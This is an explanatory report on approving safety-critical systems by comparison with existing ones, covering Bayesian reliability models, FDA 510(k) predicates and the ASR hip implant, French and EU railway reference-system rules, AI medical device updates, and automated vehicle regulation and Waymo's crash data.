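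Now suppose the developers improved the system only if it was bad, reducing a failure probability of 0.01 to 0.001. The new system is certainly no worse than the old one. But a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 37% chance of passing the test, so the test is now less able to distinguish good systems from bad ones. After a pass, there is still a 29% chance that the system is the less reliable kind, and its expected probability of failure is about 0.00036, more than three times the shortcut's figure.

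The gap between the worst case and the shortcut's estimate can grow with testing. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's expected probability of failure is about 0.001 and the improvement is certain. After 100,000 successes, the worst case is 0.0000263, but the shortcut gives about 0.000009.

### Doubts about the tests themselves

These results assume that successive tests are independent. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who is 90% confident of this, but gives a 5% probability to a success making another success more likely and 5% to it making another less likely. At first this doubt makes little difference. As successes accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system meets its target rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, reaches a peak, and then falls towards zero.

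The fall occurs because successes may cluster, which would let a mediocre system get through a very long series of tests without failing. Running more of the same tests cannot rule this out, so the assessor has to examine how engineers generate the test demands and check the system's responses.

### Evidence that a replacement is better

The confidence in improvement also needs evidence behind it. Salako and colleagues go through the main kinds and give reasons to doubt each.

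| Evidence | Why the new system or situation should be no worse | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Better development process | Developers used methods and checks that usually leave fewer faults | The new system is an unusually bad result of the better process, or the old one an unusually good result of the worse process |
| Defects removed | The new version avoids failures that the old one had | A repair introduces a more serious fault |
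| Added safety channel | The extra channel can act when the old system does not, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too | The addition interferes with the old system or introduces a design fault |
| Harsher test conditions | The tests contain more of the demands most likely to cause failure than real use will | Engineers misjudge which demands are hard, or the software that generates the tests is faulty |
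| Easier environment | The new setting contains fewer of the inputs known to cause trouble | The new setting contains something else that the system cannot handle |

An added channel provides one of the strongest arguments that the new system is better, because the argument is based on how the system works rather than on what usually happens in similar projects. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a replacement part can meet its specification better than the old part and still make the whole system less reliable if the specification does not describe what the system needs.

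The argument from harsher tests depends on arithmetic that is easy to check. Suppose real use consists of 90% routine demands, on which the system fails once in 10,000, and 10% severe ones, on which it fails once in 500. The overall probability of failure is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029.

If half of the test demands are severe, the probability of failure in the tests is 0.00105, and the system will do better in service than a good test result suggests. But if the engineers are mistaken and the system handles severe demands better than routine ones, the probability of failure is still 0.00105 in the tests but 0.00181 in service, so the tests make the system look safer than it is.

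The argument also assumes that severe demands in the tests resemble severe demands in service. The argument is stronger when engineers know from the limits of the hardware which demands are hard. If they know only that earlier software tended to fail on a certain kind of demand, they can expect the tests to be harsher on average, but they can't conclude that the tests are harsher for this particular system.

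Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where people wrongly believed that a new environment was no more demanding than the old one. Its designers reused a unit from Ariane 4 that measured the rocket's motion. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 built up more horizontal speed than the unit's software could handle, and the rocket was lost within a minute of launch. The same mathematics covers a replaced system and a changed environment, such as when an automated vehicle moves to a new city.

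### How much an improvement claim is worth

Salako and colleagues apply a revised version of the model to reactor protection software. The old software has passed 100 demands, and the regulator wants assurance that the new software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The assessor starts out 70% confident that each version meets the designers' goal of one failure in a million. After the new version passes 10,000 demands, the formula gives about 82% confidence that it meets the regulator's requirement if the assessor was 80% confident that it improved on the old one, and about 86% if the assessor was 99% confident. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that each version meets the designers' goal, increasing the confidence in improvement from 80% to 99% raises the result only from 95.6% to 96.0%.

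The improvement claim therefore adds most when the assessor has little other reason to trust the new system. Even then it adds only four percentage points in this example, so a regulator might learn more by asking for better evidence about the new software itself.

In the revised model, more success with the old system also reduces confidence in the new one beyond a certain point. The stated beliefs allow for the new system to narrowly miss its target if the old one is superb, and a long clean record makes a superb old system more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this absurd. They suggest that such a result often means the assessor has left out a belief that experience would support. They also warn assessors not to try several versions of their beliefs and keep the one with the most favourable result.

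### Credit for a developer's earlier products

A supplier may have no earlier version of the system but have a good record with other products. Zhao and colleagues treat each product as a random draw from all the products the supplier's development process could have produced. The unknown is the share of those possible products that would be fault-free.

In a simplified example, every faulty product fails on average once in 1,000 demands. Before seeing any operating record, the assessor sees a 5% chance that fewer than 90% of products are fault-free, and a 10% chance that fewer than 99% are. If ten earlier products have each passed 10,000 demands, the first probability drops from 5% to about 2.1%. Running each of the ten for a million demands leaves it at about 2.1%, because 10,000 successes already show that a product is almost certainly not faulty. Fifty products with 10,000 successes each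 would bring it down to about 0.05%, but few suppliers of protection systems have made fifty comparable products.

In a more realistic version, where faulty products can have any failure rate, a good record can even increase the doubt. When the assessor stated only minimal beliefs in advance, ten clean records raised the doubt from 5% to 5.7%, because the records might come from a process that rarely produces an unreliable product but often leaves a fault too small to show up in testing. To learn anything useful, the assessor must also assume a limit on how often the process leaves such faults.

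Zhao and colleagues imagine a regulator and a plant operator negotiating over these numbers. The operator starts with doubts of 5% and the regulator with doubts of up to 10%, and after fifty clean records they end at about 0.05% and 0.12%. In a second case, the operator thinks that at most 0.91% of products could be faulty and still pass every test, while the regulator allows for 9.8%. After the same records, the operator still ends at 0.05%, but the regulator ends at 11%, slightly more doubtful than before. The numbers are invented, but the example traces the disagreement to one assumption that the two sides could then investigate.

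The earlier products also have to be similar to the new one. Zhao and colleagues find the claim most convincing when one company has made a line of products with the same team and methods, under similar budgets and deadlines, and less convincing when the products have only a standard in common. The supplier must also not choose its examples with hindsight, since a list of successful products is weak evidence if it omits the failures.

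### Where the numbers could come from

Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and knew of no case in which anyone had quantified confidence in an improvement. They suggest that assessors could estimate this confidence from records of how often similar changes had made software worse. For bug fixes, which succeed more often than they do harm, they propose 0.5 as a cautious value for it.

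Such records would have to be long. Under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, a development method needs eight upgrades, all of them improvements, to reach 0.9, and 98 to reach 0.99. It is also hard to tell whether an upgrade was an improvement. If both versions fail less than once in 1,000 demands and neither has faced more than a few dozen, only upgrades that went badly wrong will show up in the record.

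The exact value of c often matters little once the new system has passed enough tests. In the first example, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the worst case after 1,000 successes only from 0.00104 to about 0.0013. The value of c matters more to a supplier who wants to go below the floor, because with c at 0.5 the chance that the old system is fault-free would have to exceed 50%.

Regulators already accept related methods for other purposes. Zhao and colleagues note that American nuclear guidance recommends Bayesian statistics for risk assessment, and that analysts have used Bayesian models to combine failure data on components from several German plants. Components of the same type are much easier to count and compare than custom software. For software, the Finnish regulator partly funded Helminen's work on combining test results and operating records from identical systems in different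 environments. Helminen ran the models on hypothetical data, and the published study carries a notice that its conclusions are not necessarily the regulator's position. None of these studies reports a licensing decision that relied on confidence that a new system was better than the old one.

A regulator could still use the 2020 model to examine a supplier's claim without adopting the model's figures. Suppose a supplier says that a replacement has passed 10,000 simulated demands and its expected probability of failure is no more than 1 in 10,000. If the regulator accepts a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the old system and a confidence in improvement of 0.9, the model supports the claim only if the old system has at least a 22% chance of being fault-free. The supplier would then have to produce evidence for that 22%, or a better reason to believe in the improvement. Rules for medical devices and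 railways also include a test of whether a new product is at least as safe as an existing one, but they do not require anyone to state such a probability.

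## Medical devices and railways: approval by comparison with an existing product

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can often base its whole application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a claim that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This application is called a 510(k), after the section of the law that requires it. The older device, which serves as the reference system, is called the predicate.

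The 510(k) route dates from 1976, when Congress sorted devices into three classes. General rules, such as good manufacturing practice, are enough for class I. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. A device is in class III if FDA lacks the information to say that such controls would make it reasonably safe and effective. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. A successful 510(k) submission leads instead to clearance, which is based on comparison with an existing product.

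### Five questions about a predicate

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a guide for makers and reviewers, breaks the comparison into five questions.

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, one that FDA has moved out of class III, or one that itself came through a 510(k).
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
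3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, FDA finds them equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, does it raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the application fails.
5. Are the maker's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

A surgical tool that FDA cleared for destroying heart tissue cannot serve as the predicate for a tool that treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The treatment requires burning a maze of lines into the heart, and only a clinical study can show whether patients benefit. A laser for dissecting embryos would fail the fourth question if its predicate were a mechanical tool, because the laser could harm the embryo with heat. But FDA rarely rejects a device at this step, and a new intended use accounts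 for only about one rejection in ten.

Most devices differ somewhat from their predicates, so makers usually have to supply test results. FDA first considers whether a description of the device is enough. If it isn't, FDA considers bench tests, then animal or biocompatibility studies, and finally clinical data. The law allows it to request only the minimum information needed to decide whether the devices are equivalent. In 2014 its main device office was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

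A maker whose device fails the comparison can apply for premarket approval. If the device is novel but does not pose a high risk, the maker can instead submit a De Novo request, in which FDA assesses the device without a predicate and creates a new category for it. Later devices can then use the novel device as their predicate.

### Why equivalence does not show safety

Clearance means only that FDA considers a new device no less safe and no less effective than its predicate, the existing device it is compared with. If the predicate injures one patient in ten, a new device that also injures one in ten is equivalent to it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Makers can use a predicate that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled, unless FDA formally removed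 it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

FDA defends the comparison by saying that it generally relies, in part, on the agency's earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. This argument is fair for class II devices, because FDA has considered what controls each type needs. It fails for some class III devices, for which FDA by definition lacked the information its defence depends on. An exception in the law let makers obtain clearance for these devices if the type was on sale before May 1976 and FDA had not yet ordered premarket approval for it.

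Small increases in risk can also add up over a long chain of predicates. Suppose surgeons have to replace 4% of the first implant in a chain within five years, and a regulator accepts each successor if its rate is at most one percentage point higher than its predicate's. FDA sets no such general margin, but under this rule the tenth successor could have a rate of 14% even though every device in the chain passed its comparison. Mistaken judgments can accumulate too. If the regulator has a 95% chance of being right each time it judges that a device is no worse than its predicate, and the judgments are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten successors is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A later improvement may make up for an earlier mistake, but the comparison doesn't ensure this.

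### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Metal-on-metal hips were among the class III devices that FDA could still clear. A surgeon replaces a damaged hip with a ball on a stem in the thigh bone and a cup in the pelvis. The cup usually has a plastic lining, and debris from the plastic can loosen the implant over time. Makers promoted a metal ball in a metal cup as a longer-lasting choice for younger and more active patients. The design also allowed a larger ball, which is less likely to slip out of the cup.

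FDA cleared the first ASR cup from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, on 5 August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *K040627* (2005), the company's summary of its application, lists three product lines as predicates. Two of them, DePuy's own Pinnacle and Wright Medical's Transcend, were metal-on-metal hips. The third, the Ultima, was a set of balls and adapters. Its ball is a unipolar head, which surgeons use when they replace only the ball of the joint, so it moves against the patient's cartilage rather than metal.

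Each comparison had some basis, but none of the predicates had the same design as the ASR. The ASR's cup was a single piece of metal and shallower than a half-sphere. If a surgeon set it at a steep angle, the ball could press on the rim and wear away the metal there. In some patients, the resulting cobalt and chromium particles damaged the surrounding tissue. Standard wear tests held the cup at a favourable angle, so they were poorly suited to finding this problem. An adapter between the ball and stem added another joint where metal could wear.

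FDA cleared the ASR XL, the version for total hip replacement, in July 2008, again without a clinical trial. Ardaugh and colleagues traced its ancestry through 95 devices. The predicates that most resembled the first ASR cup were also fairly new. Their applications dated from 2000 to 2002, according to their file numbers, so when FDA cleared the ASR in 2005, surgeons could not yet have known how often those hips would need replacing after ten years.

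### What the registries found

National registries record which implant a patient receives and whether a surgeon later has to replace all or part of it, which is called a revision. In 2007 the Australian registry reported an unexpectedly high revision rate for the ASR resurfacing version, which caps the patient's own bone and never reached the American market. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010) gives 5 March 2010 as the start of an American recall for one size of cup.

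On 24 August 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide, citing new figures from the registry for England and Wales. About 93,000 people had received one. In 2011 De Steiger and colleagues published a detailed analysis of the Australian data, and Langton and colleagues reported results from specialist surgeons in England, who had followed their patients closely.

| Data | ASR XL | ASR resurfacing | Other implants of the same kind |
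|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, five years | About 13% revised | About 12% revised | Not given in the recall notice |
| Australia, five years | 9.3% revised | 10.9% revised | 3.4% for total hips, 4.0% for resurfacing |
| Langton and colleagues, six years | 48.8% failed | 25% failed | None |

Langton's figures come from a small group of surgeons and may not represent all patients. But registries can make an implant look better than it is, because they count a failure only when a surgeon operates. The Australian comparison is the most useful of the three because the same registry measured both the ASR and its competitors. In that registry, the ASR XL's revision rate was nearly three times that of other total hips.

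A clinical study could have detected a difference this large. If researchers had followed 200 ASR XL patients for five years, they could have agreed to raise an alarm at 12 or more revisions. At the ordinary rate of 3.4%, they would expect about seven revisions and have about a 4% chance of a false alarm. At the ASR XL's rate of 9.3%, they would expect about 19 and have about a 96% chance of raising the alarm. A real study would need more patients because some would die or drop out, but it would still require far less observation than the billions of failure-free hours needed to confirm that an aircraft system meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The obstacle was the five-year wait, which would also have delayed good implants.

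RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, attributes the problems with metal-on-metal hips to a failure to fully appreciate the differences between successive versions. Ardaugh and colleagues put more weight on the use of predicates that nobody had shown to be safe. Both explanations fit the ASR, but the remedies differ. Closer attention to the differences would have meant testing the shallow cup at steep angles, but it would not have helped a patient whose implant reproduced the faults of an older one. Smith and colleagues' large 2012 analysis of the registry for England and Wales found that failure rates were high among metal-on-metal total hips in general and rose with the size of the ball.

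### The argument over replacing the route

FDA had by then asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, to review the 510(k) system. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that Congress had designed the route to establish equivalence and that it could not be made into a reliable test of safety and effectiveness. The committee wanted FDA to develop a new system that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. It did not claim that devices already on the market were generally unsafe, because nobody had collected the data needed to judge.

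Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran FDA's device centre, answered that the agency should not abolish the 510(k) but was open to improving it. The 2014 guidance ruled out "split predicates", where a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another. A maker may still combine features of several predicates that share an intended use. For example, a dialysis catheter may combine one predicate's tip with another's external tubing.

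FDA closed the exception for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016 by requiring premarket approval. Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reports that Ardaugh and colleagues had urged this three years earlier. In 2018 the agency said nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. The statutory comparison has not changed, but draft guidance from 2023 encourages makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, and explains when FDA may need clinical data. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, describes the draft overall as an addition to existing policy.

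Defenders of the route say it works well for most products. FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year this way and approves only a few dozen new ones through premarket approval. If every new blood pressure cuff or catheter needed its own trial, small makers would drop out and patients would wait longer for modest improvements. Recalls are also uncommon. Ralph Hall, a law professor, found that fewer than 1% of the clearances he examined had led to a class I recall, the most serious kind. Among 2,118 hip devices authorized between 1976 and 2020, makers recalled 246, but only 34 for design-related reasons.

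These figures support the route for ordinary devices better than for implants. FDA put the March 2010 recall of the ASR in class II, so a count of class I recalls would omit it. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen found in 2011 that 80 of 113 high-risk recalls involved cleared devices, although that is partly because FDA clears so many more devices than it approves. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about chains of predicates, finding that a device was about six times as likely to have a class I recall if its predicate had had one. A predicate's recall is clearly relevant to the next application, even if the link arises because some kinds of device are riskier than others.

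### France: at least as safe overall

French law also approves new systems by comparison, but sets stricter conditions for the reference system. A 2003 decree introduced the principle for urban rail as *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "globally at least equivalent". *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) now requires a new metro, tram or similar system, or a changed part of an old one, to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and others as the existing system or comparable ones. The comparison must take account of accumulated experience and advances in good engineering practice. *Décret n° 2017-439 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) sets a similar requirement for local freight lines.

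STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide by the French technical service for guided transport, explains which trade-offs are allowed when a new system must be "overall at least equivalent" in safety to an existing one. A designer may make up for a weakness in one part of the structure with a strength in another, or with an operating rule. But the designer may not offset a greater risk of derailment or fire, which could hurt many people at once, with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians. A new tram line also gets no credit for taking people out of cars, because cars are so much more dangerous that almost any tram would then pass.

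For a comparison with an existing system, the guide adds four main conditions:

- The reference has been in service for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect.
- It does a comparable job under comparable operating conditions, so a metro normally needs a metro as its reference.
- The applicant identifies every difference between the two systems and assesses it.
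- The applicant also checks the reference against current good practice and deals with any gaps.

According to the guide, matching an unsafe system can never justify opening a new one. This rule closes the gap Ardaugh and colleagues found in the American device rules. STRMTG also warns that a set of safe parts does not prove a safe system, because every line has its own connections between trains, track and surroundings. It accepts that comparison sometimes makes no sense. For example, the safety of a tram crossing depends heavily on local traffic, so a good record on one street may not predict safety on another.

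Two years is a short record for detecting problems that develop slowly. The ASR's metal-on-metal predicates would probably have met a two-year minimum, but that record would have shown little about failures in the fifth or tenth year.

### The reference system in EU railway law

The European Union has a common method for assessing significant changes to railways, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2013). The company proposing the change lists the hazards and can justify each risk by following a recognized code of practice, by comparison with a reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A reference system must meet four conditions:

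- It has proven in use that it is acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval in the country making the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It works under similar operating conditions.
- It works in a similar environment.

If the reference system meets the required conditions, the company may treat the risks it covers as acceptable and adopt its safety requirements for those risks. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the company must show that it is still at least as safe, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. If the company cannot show this, it must add safety measures. In France, *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) requires applicants for new authorizations of local passenger services to use these EU principles to demonstrate equivalence.

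"Proven in use" has a looser meaning in the EU method than in IEC 61508. The EU method accepts similar systems as well as identical ones because it deals with the differences separately. It is stricter when one country wants to rely on another's safety assessment, since the system must then run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions.

The method also accounts for small changes that add up. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it has to consider earlier safety-related changes that it judged not significant. The five 510(k) questions, by contrast, do not require a maker to add up the differences along a chain of predicates.

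Its oversight is weaker than its conditions would lead a reader to expect. An independent body assesses the company's work, but the company often appoints that body. The national authority is not allowed to demand further checks unless it can show a substantial safety risk. As with the 787 battery, a reviewer may be unable to show such a risk without the missing tests.

### A signalling example

Suppose a railway wants to install a computer-based interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from sending two trains onto the same track. The same model has worked well for eight years on ten other lines. The railway goes through the hazards one at a time.

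| Hazard | Difference from the reference lines | What the railway does |
|---|---|---|
| Two trains receive conflicting routes | None | Accepts the risk and adopts the same safety requirements |
| Points move under a train | None | The same |
| A level crossing closes too late | Trains run at 160 km/h instead of 120 km/h | Recalculates the warning distance |
| Electrical interference hides a train from the detectors | The new line is electrified, but the others use diesel trains | Applies a code of practice and tests the equipment on site |
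| A remote command reaches the wrong station | The other lines have no remote control | Estimates the risk explicitly |

On the reference lines, a train triggers the barriers 1,000 metres before the crossing. At 120 km/h this gives road users 30 seconds of warning. At 160 km/h it gives only 22.5 seconds, so the railway has to move the trigger point out to about 1,330 metres to keep the same warning time. If nobody listed the higher speed as a deviation, the trigger point could stay at 1,000 metres, and the crossing would be more dangerous even if the interlocking worked perfectly.

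Ten installations running for eight years accumulate about 700,000 hours of service. By the 3/p rule, even a record with no dangerous failures shows only that they occur less than about once in 234,000 hours. For an explicit estimate, the EU method uses a benchmark of one failure in a billion operating hours where a failure could directly cause a catastrophe. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the safety analysis of the original interlocking, which the method also allows the railway to use.

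### AI-enabled devices and their predicates

The FDA clears most medical software that uses AI through the same 510(k) route as hip implants and catheters. Its public list had 1,247 AI-enabled devices in July 2025, 956 of them in radiology, and passed 1,300 by the end of that year.

A chain of predicates can move from one medical task to another, as happened with software that sorts scans by urgency. In February 2018 FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, which alerts specialists to a possible blocked artery in the brain. Aidoc, an Israeli company, then used ContaCT as the predicate for software that flags bleeding in the brain, and later obtained clearance for versions that look for blood clots in the lungs and fractures in the neck. FDA could treat the intended use as the same each time because the software moves an urgent scan up the queue and a doctor still reads it. But accuracy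 in detecting blocked arteries is not evidence that a program can detect neck fractures.

FDA therefore requires performance tests for each of these products. The predicate mainly determines the software's category and what its maker has to test, while the evidence of accuracy has to come from tests of the new product. This division is sensible if the tests are good.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI-based devices that FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates. These findings show that a cleared device can differ greatly from the devices before it in the chain. The study found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, so it does not show that these differences harmed patients.

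The tests behind these devices vary widely. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed public summaries for 903 AI-enabled devices. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (about 56%) and said they had done none for 218. Only 12 devices had a randomized trial. Many studies used stored scans, which can show whether software finds a fracture but not how doctors act on its warnings. Lee and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which occurred within a year of authorization. A recall can concern an ordinary software fault, so these numbers do not measure how often the AI gave wrong answers.

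### Approving updates before they exist

AI software raises a further difficulty because its makers want to keep retraining it. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k). In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to authorize predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes future changes and FDA agrees to them in advance. FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

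In a plan, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting another application. The device must keep its intended use and, if it came through a 510(k), remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The law also keeps these updates out of the chain of predicates. Anyone who later uses the device as a predicate must compare the new product with the version FDA reviewed, not a version changed under the plan.

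A program that finds wrist fractures on X-rays might have a plan that allows its maker to retrain it for new brands of scanner, provided a test shows with 95% confidence that it still detects at least 90% of fractures. If an updated version finds 920 of 1,000 fractures in new images, the lower confidence bound is about 90.6%, and the maker may release the update. The fixed 90% floor prevents small losses in accuracy from accumulating without limit, as they could if the maker compared each version only with the last.

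FDA is giving credit here to a test procedure for software that does not yet exist, so the details of the procedure matter a great deal. A version that detects exactly 90% of fractures has about a 5% chance of passing. If the maker trains 20 such versions and tests each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If the maker tests every version of a program on the same images, it may gradually tune the program to that set. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts, require the maker to record failures, and reserve some images for a final test. It would also require monitoring after release, since a new scanner may produce images unlike any in the test set.

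## Automated vehicles: approval before a fleet record, and transfer between cities

Makers of automated cars usually compare them with human drivers rather than with an earlier product. This makes it hard to prove an improvement in the worst outcome, because fatal crashes are rare for the distance people drive. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, set the 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013 against nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which gives about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse takes

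3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

Smith (2018) quoted this figure in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, four days after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even that would only rule out a death rate worse than the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule, just 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to rule out a worse injury rate. A company can therefore learn something about injuries years before it can learn much about deaths.

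The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, a company that promises to match them needs 550 million miles of driving to show that it does.

### What regulators accept instead

None of the main rules on automated driving requires anything close to these distances. In June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the draft centres on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must specify the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system can handle (its operational design domain). It must also have a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling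 risks from development through use, with regular internal and external audits.

The manufacturer may use track tests, road tests and simulation, but must show that its simulations are credible. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use them to update its hazard analysis.

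The draft has no numerical pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN session that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a technology that no fixed list of tests could cover, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes the standard as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but nobody keeps crash statistics for such drivers. The rules also exclude systems that modify themselves in real time, so the software an authority reviewed cannot change by itself on the road.

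The global regulation takes effect only through national law. Sidley thinks the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, will almost certainly not copy it. A companion UN regulation is meant for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Even then, driverless vehicles will need national approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

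The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to address set traffic scenarios, such as another car cutting in or a stationary obstacle that appears when the car in front changes lane. Authorities also assess the manufacturer's management system and the credibility of virtual tests. After approval, manufacturers must report specified data and events from the vehicles' use.

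The 2022 text suggested a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American average. Confirming it from driving data alone would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. A manufacturer could propose another measure if it showed that the risk was still reasonable. The figure is a target for the manufacturer's argument in its safety case, much like the shutdown rate that engineers must aim for in a new airliner.

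Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Before authorising a vehicle, the government has to find that it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. Withholding safety information can be a crime. After authorisation, the government must monitor and report on how the vehicles perform, and inspectors can investigate incidents. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services before then. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

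California sets minimum test distances. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each test stage must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rule's text, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also requires a safety case and a year of data on collisions, hard braking and, for fully driverless cars, vehicles that got stuck. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes.

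Fifty thousand miles is 1/5,500 of RAND's figure. A car that injured people ten times as often as human drivers do would still have about a 68% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. Test miles can reveal a car that drives badly every day, but the argument that a car is safer than a human driver has to come from the safety case.

| Rules | What the authority credits before deployment | What follows deployment |
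|---|---|---|
| UN, 2026 | Safety case, audited management system, credible tests and simulations | Monitoring, investigation and reports of safety-relevant events |
| EU, 2022 | Handling of set scenarios, management system, credible virtual tests | Reports of specified data and events |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Ability to drive safely and legally, and a company responsible for the driving | Government monitoring and incident investigations |
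| California, 2026 | Minimum miles in each test stage, a year of operating data, safety case | Reports on mileage, collisions, system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking |

The California DMV can also limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it operates in. It needs honest reports from companies to use these powers well. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

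### Waymo before and after launch

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Arizona required a written statement that the vehicles met certain conditions but did not review the safety evidence, so Waymo itself decided how much credit to give its tests.

That month the company published a record of 6.1 million miles of automated driving with a safety driver and 65,000 miles without one. It listed 47 collisions or minor contacts, including 18 that actually happened and 29 from simulations of what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

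At the human rate, 6.1 million miles would produce about 0.07 deaths, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence about the car's death rate. The simulated collisions were more informative because they revealed mistakes that safety drivers had corrected. But the simulated collisions' number and severity depend on how accurately Waymo modelled the car and the people around it.

Waymo also tried to get evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. In 2021 its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the Phoenix area and substituted its automated driver for the people involved. The automated driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is the harder test, because initiating the crash often involved speeding or running a red light, which the software does not normally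 do. In 2022 the researchers added a simulated human driver who was sober and always watching the road. This simulated human avoided 62.5% of a set of crashes, and Waymo's automated driver avoided 75%. The simulated human is closer to the "competent and careful" standard than the national average is, but the comparison covers few crashes, and Waymo built both the automated driver and the simulated human.

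Data from real crashes has since provided better evidence. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates on similar roads in the same cities.

| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
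| Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39–99% |

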